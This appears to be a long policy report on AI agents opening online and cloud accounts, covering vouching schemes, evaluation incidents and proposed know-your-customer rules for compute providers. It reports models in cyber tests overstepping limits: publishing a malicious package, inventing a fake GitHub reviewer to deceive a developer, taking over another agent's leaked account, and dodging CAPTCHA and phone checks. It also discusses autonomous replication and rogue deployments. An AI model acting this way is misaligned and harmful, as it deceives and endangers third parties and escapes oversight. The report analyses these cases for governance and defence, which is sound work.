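A second account that the agent opens and the user never mentioned is harder to classify. If a host requires a confirmed email address and the agent creates a mailbox to provide one, the mailbox is an ordinary step. If the free allowance runs out and the agent opens another free account with the same host, it has avoided a limit that the user would normally have to accept. The ordinary-means test makes that second account self-opened, even if it is in the user's real name. Someone could reasonably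 call it delegated, since the user set the task and benefits from the result. The provider can bill the same person either way, so the disagreement is mostly about who is to blame.

The last case is a user who sets an agent to run a small online service and then forgets about it. The account is still delegated, even though nobody supervises it any more, because the three names describe how an account came to exist. Usually the arrangement ends when the card expires or the owner notices the charges. An agent that earned money and paid from its own wallet could carry on. If it opened a new account two years later, the original request might still cover it, but the person the provider could identify might not know the account existed.

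### Accounts that a platform vouches for

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which rents out computing as well as screening traffic, announced a scheme it had designed with Stripe that lets agents open Cloudflare accounts on behalf of users. The user signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent chooses a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity to the provider. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare customer, Cloudflare asks the user to give the agent access to the existing account. Otherwise it immediately creates an account and gives the agent credentials for it.

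Stripe also sends a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. By default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. InfoQ counts four steps that still need a human: signing in to Stripe, accepting Cloudflare's terms of service, setting up billing and deciding which code changes to adopt.

Cloudflare relies on Stripe's relationship with the user. It doesn't check whether a person is present at signup, because the applicant is known to be software. The Stripe sign-in gives Cloudflare some evidence that the user started the project, which a passport photograph can't provide. A thief with the user's Stripe login could also start a project, so the strength of this evidence depends on how secure the sign-in is.

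How much Stripe knows about the user also varies. If the user's Stripe account has no payment method, the agent asks for one when it is needed. Stripe may therefore vouch for someone while knowing little more than their email address, at least until the first purchase. Other platforms may know even less. Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place, and its announcement sets no minimum standard for checking those users. If a company that makes a coding agent lets people join with an unconfirmed email address, Cloudflare could inherit that weakness, much as Hotmail's weak signup check once made Twitter's email check easy to pass. Cloudflare does ask interested platforms to contact it, so it may be able to turn some away.

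The $100 cap limits the provider's loss if the card turns out to be stolen and protects an honest user whose agent malfunctions. Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, imagines an agent that keeps retrying a failed request and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill overnight. If the charges all went to one provider, the default cap would stop them at $100. But the cap applies to each provider separately, and the catalogue lists several dozen, so an agent that reached the limit at 30 of them would spend $3,000 in a month.

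The catalogue also includes Twilio, which sells phone numbers and messaging, and AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents. An agent can therefore get an email address, a phone number and a means of payment through one identified user. When somebody abuses an account, investigators can trace all three to the same Stripe login.

InfoQ reported that no other major cloud provider offered anything comparable at the time, and that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all required a person to create the account. It also quoted readers who doubted the idea, including one who joked that having to register domains by hand had been limiting their ability to commit fraud. Another recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io.

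### Accounts that expire after an hour

Cloudflare later added a second scheme for agents that run unattended and can't wait for someone to click through a sign-in page. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that any agent can now put a program online without a signup. Cloudflare creates a temporary account and gives the agent a link to pass to a person. If someone follows the link within 60 minutes and signs in or signs up, the account and any databases the agent has created become theirs permanently. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account.

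During that hour, Cloudflare can't tell which of the three kinds of account it is. If a person claims the account, they have at least adopted it, and Cloudflare can then treat it as delegated. An unclaimed account may have come from a user who lost interest, a fraudster, or an agent that nobody had asked to publish anything. Cloudflare doesn't need to find out which, because the account will soon disappear. The identity check therefore happens when the customer wants to keep the account, instead of before it opens.

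A short life limits what an abuser can do with one account, but not how many accounts they can request. An hour is long enough to show a fake login page to a batch of victims. Chatterjee and colleagues say temporary accounts have other limitations, but they don't list them or give figures for abuse. They also point to auth.md, a similar scheme from the login-software company WorkOS that lets agents open accounts at any service that adopts it, so Cloudflare's experience may soon matter to other services.

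### Hosting sold to software wallets

Some small hosts have long sold servers for cryptocurrency and asked for little more than an email address. x402, Coinbase's payment system for software, makes even the email address unnecessary. The seller's server sends a price, the customer's software signs a payment from its wallet, and the seller's server delivers the purchase. A host that sold computing this way would need no signup form, since each payment would cover the next period of use.

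These purchases don't fit the three kinds well. A person who puts money in a wallet and tells an agent to rent a server has asked for the server and may have nothing to hide, but the host can't identify them. The purchase looks the same to the host if a criminal funded the wallet or if the agent earned the money itself. Payment in advance protects the host from unpaid bills, so the host may have little commercial reason to ask for a name.

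The closest measurement comes from the *INFERMAL* study, which found that accepting cryptocurrency was associated with more phishing domains, but registrars sell domain names, not computing. It isn't known how many agents pay for hosting from their own wallets. An agent would first have to get some money, and one of the most capable models of 2026 failed to do that.

### A model that needed an email address

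Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a signup by an agent that nobody had told to open an account. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model was in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that had built the exercise.

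Mythos 5 found setup instructions for the fictional company's staff that included installing a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. To do that it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email provider it tried required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, found none, and then tried to raise money for one. According to a follow-up Anthropic published in September, it tried to use login details for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed too, it found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number and used the new address to register with PyPI.

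The phone check stopped the agent from opening an account with that provider because the agent had no money for a code, not because anyone recognised it as software. A code would probably have cost well under a dollar, so the check wouldn't stop a human fraudster or the same model with a small budget.

The model also didn't need to pass the email provider's phone check, because another provider had none. PyPI blocks some disposable email services, but it hadn't blocked the one the model found. A service that relies on email confirmation therefore has a check only as strong as that of the weakest mailbox provider it accepts, and an agent that keeps looking will eventually find a weak one.

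The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's leaked credentials to get into a database. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package, so the registry caught the abuse only after signup.

This was one run under unusual conditions. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks, though the model had been through its ordinary safety training. The model's task, a capture-the-flag exercise, was also to attack something. In July Anthropic explained the incident mainly by the model's mistaken belief that everything was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the model had explained away clear evidence that the internet was real. When researchers re-ran the exercise with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour hardly changed,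 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found four incidents this serious, including the original three, which suggests that they are rare in its own testing. The search was for severe cases, so it doesn't show how often models open accounts without doing any damage. Anthropic also found that the filters on its commercial models would have blocked the three main incidents, so in ordinary use the AI company may stop an agent like this before a signup check has to.

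### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

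In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for names connected with the exercise. Coincidental matches led it to mistake two unconnected developers for targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It opened a GitHub account and offered one of them a code change that contained malware. It then opened a second account, posed as a user affected by the crash the change was supposed to fix, and urged the developer to accept the change. The developer refused. AISI says the agent was never instructed to deceive anyone.

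WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) describes the checks that the agents met and quotes AISI's log of events. WorkOS sells protection against fake signups, so it has a reason to emphasise the failures. The table combines its description with Anthropic's.

| Check | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number for a mailbox | Anthropic | the agent couldn't get a number and used another provider |
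| PyPI's block on disposable email addresses | Anthropic | the agent's provider wasn't on the blocked list |
| CAPTCHA at GitHub | AISI | the agent failed, then signed up over a different connection and met no CAPTCHA |
| CAPTCHAs at other signups | AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol passed four |
| CAPTCHA at PyPI | AISI | an agent failed its only attempt |

The GitHub result illustrates a weakness of scoring applicants by risk. A CAPTCHA stopped this agent when GitHub showed it one, but GitHub didn't show one to every applicant, and the agent could apply again. The PyPI results also suggest this weakness, since the registry admitted Mythos 5 in one test and refused an agent in another. These are notable events from a log, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, and neither incident is described as involving a payment card or document check.

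When one service suspended an agent's account, the agent appealed as though it were a person. GitLab, Google and others rely on appeals to help honest customers whom their checks reject. If agents can write convincing appeals effortlessly, staff will have to review more appeals and will have less reason to trust them.

Later agents didn't have to pass the checks. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with others working on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that it had also published an access token, which works like a password, and that agents in separate runs found the token and took over the account. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model from the one that had opened the account, and it went on to register with further services. The signup check had examined only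 the account's first user, as happens with accounts that people sell or rent out.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also found that its instructions had been wrong in some runs, which made the exercise appear to have no solution within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of how agents normally behave, but it matters much less for what the test shows about signup checks, because GitHub and PyPI were running their ordinary defences.

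### Repeating the incident in simulation

AISI then tested how common this behaviour is. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider's software, and creating a fake identity was one of the stages. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short.

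| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the rules, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the rules, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | outside the rules, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the rules, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the rules, or harmful |
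| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Signup checks were among the practical barriers. In one run, Mythos 5 couldn't get a mailbox and wrote, "GitHub account path captcha-dead." Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but delivered malicious code in only 8%, although it often ran out of room before the exercise ended. GPT-5.5 never delivered any, mostly because it didn't find a way. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that such models could attack more often where attacks were easier.

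A signup check can therefore be the only thing that stops some models, and it will stop fewer of them as they improve. Other models decide against the attack, so they never test the check. A provider can't tell these two cases apart until a newer version of the first kind of model gets past the check.

The simulation provides little evidence of how well real checks work, because another AI model simulated the internet and determined how hard each CAPTCHA was. The low rates for Anthropic's newest models are also hard to interpret, because those models often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

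### Whether a model can rent its own computing

An agent that could open a cloud account and pay for it could also run a copy of itself there. Researchers call this autonomous replication, and AISI has tested for it since before the July incident. RepliBench, published by AISI in April 2025, split the process into 20 groups of tasks that covered obtaining a model's files, money and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. Models could start machines at a cloud provider, but they struggled to pass identity checks.

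Success once in ten attempts is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, a model that meets it half the time has only about a 7% chance of succeeding on any single attempt. That may be enough against a signup form that allows unlimited retries, but not against a provider that locks out applicants after a few failures. AISI later reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though in controlled settings rather than against live services.

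In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts at live, free services and used them for attacks. Nobody reported that either model had tried to copy itself or had rented a machine. A GitHub account includes some free computing, which PurpleUrchin's operators used for cryptocurrency mining in 2022, but it isn't enough to run a large AI model.

Running even a modest model continuously takes specialised chips. If a suitable chip rented for $2 an hour, a month would cost $1,440, and the $100 default cap in the Stripe scheme would pay for about two days. An agent without a user's money would have to earn or steal the rest every month, and Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money for a phone code. Free trials are an exception, which gives providers another reason to limit how much computing a new account can use before it has paid.

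An agent inside an AI company may not need an account anywhere. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) considers it plausible that some of these companies' agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep running without people knowing, and that they had a reason to do so. The study didn't test replication or signup. But an agent that started such a deployment on its developer's own machines would already have computing power, so it wouldn't go through a cloud provider's signup check.

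## The argument for making cloud providers refuse agents' own accounts

An AI agent that escapes from its developer needs another computer to run on, and the usual way to get one is to rent it. Some people who worry about such agents want cloud providers to give computing only to applicants with a real person or company behind them. Providers would have to refuse any account that an agent opens without having been asked to.

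### Why hosting looks like the place to stop an agent

Most software costs almost nothing to run, so a computer worm can live on any machine it breaks into. A large AI model needs specialised chips, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI policy, calls this running cost the only thing intrinsic to AI that stops agents from copying themselves without limit. It discusses a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could still have switched them off, and didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to buy computing power.

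An agent that rented its own machine would remove a safeguard, because its developer wouldn't control the machine and no customer would see a strange bill and complain.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps by which an agent could become independent. At first, a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing, and can shut it down by withdrawing them. Later, it earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host or on an account that required someone's identity, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. It becomes independent only when it can rent new machines and move itself to them faster than anyone can take its machines away.

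Supporters favor a signup check because it applies at that last step, when an agent tries to open its own cloud account. The provider is an identifiable company already dealing with the applicant, and it can refuse before any harm occurs. A refused agent stays on systems where someone can still shut it down.

Many agents are small programs that send requests to a model on an AI company's computers. Such a program can run on a server that costs a few dollars a month, but it also needs an account with the AI company, which can close that account. The same reasoning therefore applies to both the cloud provider and the AI company.

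### Supporters and doubters

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States require companies that rent out computing to identify their largest customers, following the rules for banks. Their main concern was who trains the most powerful models, but in a footnote they imagine an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing, and they say providers should make sure that those who get access are "legitimate legal entities". Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of providers as intermediaries in AI regulation in *Governing Through the Cloud*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny unverified users large amounts of computing.

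A size threshold spares ordinary customers, but it would also miss a runaway agent that rents little computing. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which common estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips does at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so an agent running one nonstop at full speed would take about 80 years to reach the threshold. A rule against agents opening their own accounts therefore has to cover small rentals. Egan and Heim also mention light checks for everybody and thorough ones for the largest customers, and the American proposal of 2024 would have covered even free trials.

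*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the argument most directly. It proposes that people register their agents, and that an agent must present a credential whenever it obtains computing, payment or data from somebody else. An unregistered agent could still break into a computer, a problem the paper leaves to network security, but it could get fewer resources as more services required the credential. The paper compares the scheme with company registration and financial licences, which don't prevent every harm either.

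Some writers think agents would get around such a rule. Qu and colleagues write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across several providers and countries and pay with cryptocurrency. According to an essay in Hyperdimensional, self-sustaining agents are inevitable whatever the regulation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts self-copying agents "at the edge" of what rules for the organisations that deploy agents can address, since nobody has the authority to shut them down everywhere.

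Industry groups had already objected to the 2024 proposal, which was aimed at foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, said there was no evidence that identity checks would reduce abuse, and quoted a presidential advisory committee that had reached the same conclusion in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes of good security practice.

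The proposal needs five things to be true:

1. A provider can tell at signup that no person asked for the account.
2. Checks that bulk fraudsters pass cheaply will still stop an agent.
3. An agent that one provider refuses can't simply get in at another.
4. The cost to honest customers, including people whose agents act with permission, is acceptable.
5. When a provider accepts such an account, a regulator can show that it was at fault.

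### Can a provider tell that nobody asked?

Cloud providers cannot refuse only the accounts that agents open for themselves, because a signup form looks the same whether the agent is obeying its user, working for a fraudster or acting for itself. American banks had the same problem in October 2026, when customers began giving their passwords to AI assistants. Banks cannot tell an agent that logs in this way from the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

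Better methods of recognising agents do not establish who is applying for an account. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* explains that websites can increasingly identify which agent is visiting, but not who sent it or what that person authorised. Google Cloud now gives its customers' agents individual identities, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), so a customer can see which agent did what. These identities depend on the customer already having an account, so they give Google no information about a stranger who applies for one.

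Supporters can reply that a provider could ask every applicant for proof that a person is behind the account and refuse those without it, which is what Egan and Heim's phrase about legal entities amounts to. An agent without that proof would be refused even if nobody realised it was an agent.

This version of the proposal is much better than the original, but it proves less. Even a passport and a face match don't show what the person thought they were agreeing to. If the provider accepts companies as customers, an AI agent could use a company instead of a person. Nearly half of the company formation agents who replied to researchers' test emails didn't ask for proper identification.

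The Hyperdimensional essay also describes meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose. They could open an account in their own name, pass every check, give the agent the password and lose interest. Even a perfect signup check would accept this delegated account.

Asking for proof also means asking everyone, just as checking foreigners under the 2024 proposal would have meant checking Americans too.

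### Whether an agent can pass checks that fraudsters pass

Fraudsters get through most signup checks for pennies because they have money, documents and people to help them. An agent acting alone may have none of these. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 couldn't obtain a phone number that would probably have cost well under a dollar.

Evidence about what agents can earn is weak. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance jobs such as animation and architectural design, in which even leading agents completed about 2.5%. Newer models would probably do better. They also cite one developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, presumably paid into an account owned by a person. At the cheapest rate they mention, about $1 an hour, a week of computing costs $168, so the blogging agent could have covered its costs with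 $32 left over. With eight advanced chips at $2 an hour each, the week would have cost $2,688.

But an agent needs only one account to start, and could spend a week's income on it, easily enough for an American phone code at 26 cents or a forged image of an identity document at $15. Qu and colleagues note that platforms already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, so lacking a human helper may not stop agents for long either.

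Strict document checks would raise the price of a working account. In the US government's tests, the best system wrongly accepted 0.88% of forgeries, according to its maker. If a forged image costs $15 and every attempt has that chance of passing, a working account costs about $1,700, or more than eight weeks of the blogging agent's income. Another system in the same test accepted 13.8%, which would lower the cost to about $109. No published test measures how often an AI agent, acting alone, passes a document check at a cloud provider.

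An agent might instead use a stolen login, which avoids the signup check. *Law at the Speed of AI* would still require such an agent to present its credential, but the provider would first have to notice that an agent was using the login, which the banks couldn't do. The Hyperdimensional essay predicts that self-sustaining agents will be drawn to crime because competition among them will push down the price of honest online work.

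Another problem with relying on an agent's poverty is that the signup check and the bill stop many of the same agents. An agent that can't raise $15 for a false document can't raise $168 a week for computing either, so without a check it would still stop when its money ran out. An agent that can pay $168 every week can probably afford the document, and the agents that get past both the check and the bill are the ones people worry about. Free trials are the exception, because there the check stops penniless agents that the bill wouldn't.

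### Fifty applications

Suppose each provider accepts an agent's application 5% of the time. The chance that 50 providers all refuse is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, so at least one accepts 92% of the time. By its 14th application, the agent has a better than even chance of being accepted at least once. The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance for other values.

| Chance of acceptance at each provider | 10 applications | 50 applications | 200 applications |
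|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To limit an agent to a one-in-20 chance of opening an account over 50 applications, providers could accept only about one in 1,000 such applications. Even the best document system in the government tests accepted forgeries at nearly nine times that rate.

These figures wrongly assume that the attempts are independent. Many providers buy document checks from the same few vendors, and a forgery that one vendor's software rejects will probably fail wherever that software runs. In the extreme case, 5% of agents have an identity that passes everywhere and 95% have one that passes nowhere. The average acceptance rate is still 5%, but only 5% of agents get in, even after 50 applications each. If instead half of agents have no chance and half have a 10% chance at each provider, about 50% get in.

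But differences between providers raise an agent's chance of getting an account somewhere. If 48 providers always refuse and two always accept, the average acceptance rate is 4%, but every agent that tries all 50 succeeds. This is close to what happened with Mythos 5, which needed a mailbox and found one provider that didn't ask for a phone number. Agents can also learn from a refusal and correct whatever caused it.

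The 92% shows that a rate which sounds strict at one provider may be loose across a market, but it isn't a forecast. No one has measured how much abuse moves between cloud hosts after an identity rule, though the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) says hackers move quickly to replacement hosting and that foreign resellers may not track who their customers are. Spammers moved from Chinese domain names to Russian ones within weeks.

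Providers could share lists of the applicants they refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says customer checks are straightforward for one provider, and that the difficulty is coordinating several, because a refused customer can split its use among them. Egan and Heim recommend sharing information but warn that American competition law may restrict it. They add that regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and that a technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

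If 40 of the 50 providers share a list that works perfectly, an agent gets one attempt among them and ten elsewhere, and its chance of success falls from 92% to 43%. But the other ten are likely to be less careful. If each of them accepts the agent 20% of the time, its chance rises back to 90%.

Blocklists catch applicants who reuse something they have used before, such as a document, card or device. An agent with a new false identity won't be on the list, but it must buy another identity for each attempt. If each document costs $15 and 5% are accepted, a working account costs $300 on average. Without a list, the agent could try the same $15 document everywhere.

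A shared list would also spread mistakes. If each provider wrongly refuses 1% of honest people, and the errors are independent, two providers in a row will refuse one honest person in 10,000. With a shared list, a single mistake would get one in 100 refused everywhere, including people whose stolen documents an agent has used. A list of agents would be even less precise. Biometric Update describes Cloudflare's example of an assistant who runs errands for four clients. When one client uses her to guess passwords, the bank can only ban her, which locks out the other three.

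### What honest applicants would pay

The share of a check's refusals that fall on honest people depends on how common agent-opened cloud accounts are, and no count of them exists. The closest figure is in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), which reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions and unauthorised payments. The true number is certainly higher, because the database misses incidents that nobody noticed or reported, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to matter compared with ordinary signup fraud.

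If agents open ten of the hypothetical service's 1,000,000 accounts for themselves, which is probably a high estimate, a check that stops 90% of them stops nine. If the check also refuses 1% of the 980,000 honest applicants, it turns away 9,800 people, or about 1,100 for each agent stopped. At the error rate of the best vendor in the government's study of complete document checks, it turns away about 11,400 for each agent stopped.

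The Commerce Department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that banks spend $500 to $4,500 on a review and take 31 to 210 days. Checking 1,000,000 signups would cost about $4.3 million per agent stopped at $39 a check, and about $56 million at $500. The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking one person's passport, which software can do in minutes, and even the $39 estimate may be too high for a small account.

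The calculation also attributes the whole cost of the checks to stopping agents, although the same checks would stop thousands of ordinary fraudsters. The cost of the rule should include only the checks that providers wouldn't have made anyway. This could be modest for a large provider that already verifies risky applicants, but it is nearly the full cost of the checks for a small host that currently asks only for an email address and a card. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized.

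The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues from banking that such rules yield little. In one year, American banks spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the tax authority. That comparison is too harsh, because it leaves out other agencies' investigations and any crime the reports deterred. The paper's stronger argument is that criminals will lie while honest firms answer truthfully, so the rule filters "for candor, more so than criminality". The paper also warns that the stored records would attract thieves.

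Supporters have one strong reply, from Qu and colleagues, who argue that rare doesn't mean unimportant and point to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Spending $4.3 million to stop an agent is worthwhile if it would have done $100 million of damage, but not if it would have run out of money in a week. The disagreement is about how much harm a typical account that an agent opens for itself would do, and there are too few known cases to settle that.

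People who have agents open accounts for them are the other group at risk. A poll by SEON, which sells fraud prevention, found that 68% of 2,026 American adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, according to Biometric Update. Few of those tasks can involve renting a server. But if even 5% of the hypothetical service's honest applicants used an agent, that would be 49,000 people. If a provider can't tell these applicants' accounts from the ten that agents open for themselves, and faces a fine for accepting any of the ten, it can easily comply by refusing all agents.

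JPMorgan and Citigroup did much the same in October 2026, barring outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, though they didn't face a fine for letting them in. According to National Law Review, their concerns included security and the fear that agents would move customers' savings to better-paying accounts. Schemes such as Cloudflare's with Stripe, where a platform vouches for the user, would keep many delegated agents from being blocked. The harm to delegated agents therefore depends on how quickly such schemes spread and whether the law recognises them.

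### Proving that a provider is at fault

When an agent does harm from a rented machine, there may be nobody to sue. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, observe that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator who can be made to comply. The host can be identified, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a runaway agent's actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed it, so the host isn't the only party that could be held responsible.

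If the offence is accepting an account that an agent opened for itself, the regulator has to prove that no person asked the agent to open it. The evidence for that is in the agent's records. Anthropic and AISI could reconstruct what Mythos 5 did because they were running the tests and had kept the logs. A cloud provider has only a name, a card that worked and a list of network addresses. If the agent ran its own copy of a freely available model on the rented machine, its records may have disappeared with the account.

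A law can avoid this by making it an offence to fail to carry out a required check. A regulator can prove that from the provider's files without knowing anything about the agent. Egan and Heim describe how a similar rule worked in banking. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also became more evasive. A regulator could send hosts planted applications, as researchers did with company formation agents. That would show which hosts skip their checks and measure how often AI agents get through.

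A provider that does everything required but is deceived by a stolen passport has committed no offence, even though the agent has obtained an account, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent. Punishing that provider anyway would cover such cases, but the provider could have reduced its risk only by turning more people away.

Banks have instead made customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent makes as authorised by the customer, and under JPMorgan's, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Cloud providers could write the same into their contracts, making users responsible for accounts that agents open in their names without permission. That would settle who pays the bill for those accounts, but it wouldn't help when an agent signs up under an invented name.

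### Stopping every case or delaying most

A law meant to stop every case would have to bind hosts in every country, keep acceptance rates near one in 1,000, and cover stolen logins and people who release agents deliberately. It fails all three conditions. It would also place the heaviest burden on honest customers, because a provider that must never accept an agent will refuse anyone it has doubts about.

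A law meant to delay most cases needs much less, and the evidence treats it more kindly, as the table shows.

| Condition | Evidence | To stop every case | To delay most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider can tell that nobody asked | against it, though a provider can demand proof of a person | fails | proof of a person is enough |
| Checks stop an agent | one agent short of money failed a phone check; no test of document checks | fails | holds for agents with little money |
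| Refusal survives displacement | no data on hosting; spammers switched countries within weeks | fails | holds only if lists are shared and few hosts stay outside |
| Acceptable cost | base rate unknown, probably tiny; harm per account unknown | probably fails | depends on how many checks are new |
| Fault can be shown | shown in banking for skipped checks, but not for acceptance itself | fails | holds for skipped checks |

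Delay helps because an agent still looking for a host must be running elsewhere, usually on its developer's or user's machine, where somebody may notice it. Without shared lists the delay is short, since software can fill in 50 forms in an afternoon. With them, the agent has to find money for each new identity. If it earns $200 a week and a working account costs $300, it needs about ten and a half days on average. If the people responsible take a week on average to discover it, and both discovery and getting an account are equally likely on any day, the agent gets its account first about 40% of the time. A check ten times as strict would raise the average wait to 15 weeks and lower that chance to about 6%. All of these inputs are guesses. If nobody is watching the agent, it will eventually get an account however strict the check is.

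Refusal also slows an agent that already has an account and is applying for more. Under Qu and colleagues' condition, an agent keeps spreading only if new copies appear faster than providers remove old ones. If each copy sends two applications a day and 5% succeed, it gains a new account every ten days on average, so the copies eventually die out if providers close accounts in less than ten days. Halving the acceptance rate would give providers 20 days. Closing accounts twice as fast would have the same effect without refusing more applicants.

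## Rules that ask less of the signup check

A provider that must refuse self-opened accounts has to find out whether anybody asked for them, which the signup form doesn't show. Other rules could instead require the provider to know who is responsible for each account, restrict what new accounts can do, or accept a credential issued by somebody else.

### A person who answers for the account

Under a responsible-person rule, a person or company must answer for what happens in each account, no matter who or what filled in the signup form. The provider records their name, checks it to the standard the law sets, and keeps a way to reach them, but it doesn't need to detect agents.

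*How to Count AIs* (2026) explains why the link to a person matters, using an imagined investigation into unauthorised network access. The logs show an agent that calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", but that name doesn't show whether Anthropic, a business or a single user sent it. The paper calls the link between an agent and whoever sent it "thin identity", and argues that without it a court can't begin to consider whether anyone was negligent.

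The rule suits delegated accounts because the user gives their own details and accepts responsibility. A provider therefore has no reason to refuse the 49,000 honest applicants in the earlier example who sent an agent to sign up. It is less clear what the user owes if the agent exceeds its instructions. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate.

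If the customer is a company, the provider knows whom to bill, but the company may not know which employee's agent caused a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three ways this can happen: agents share a login, one agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the company's systems never link the agent to anybody. These gaps seem common. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest on credentials made for people.

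For concealed accounts, the rule works only as well as the identity check behind it. If the identity is synthetic, there is no real person to hold responsible, and if it is stolen, the named person is a victim who needs a quick way to disown the account. The rule works better against borrowed identities, because people who lend their names become answerable for the consequences and may refuse or demand more money. It does little to deter lenders who have nothing to lose.

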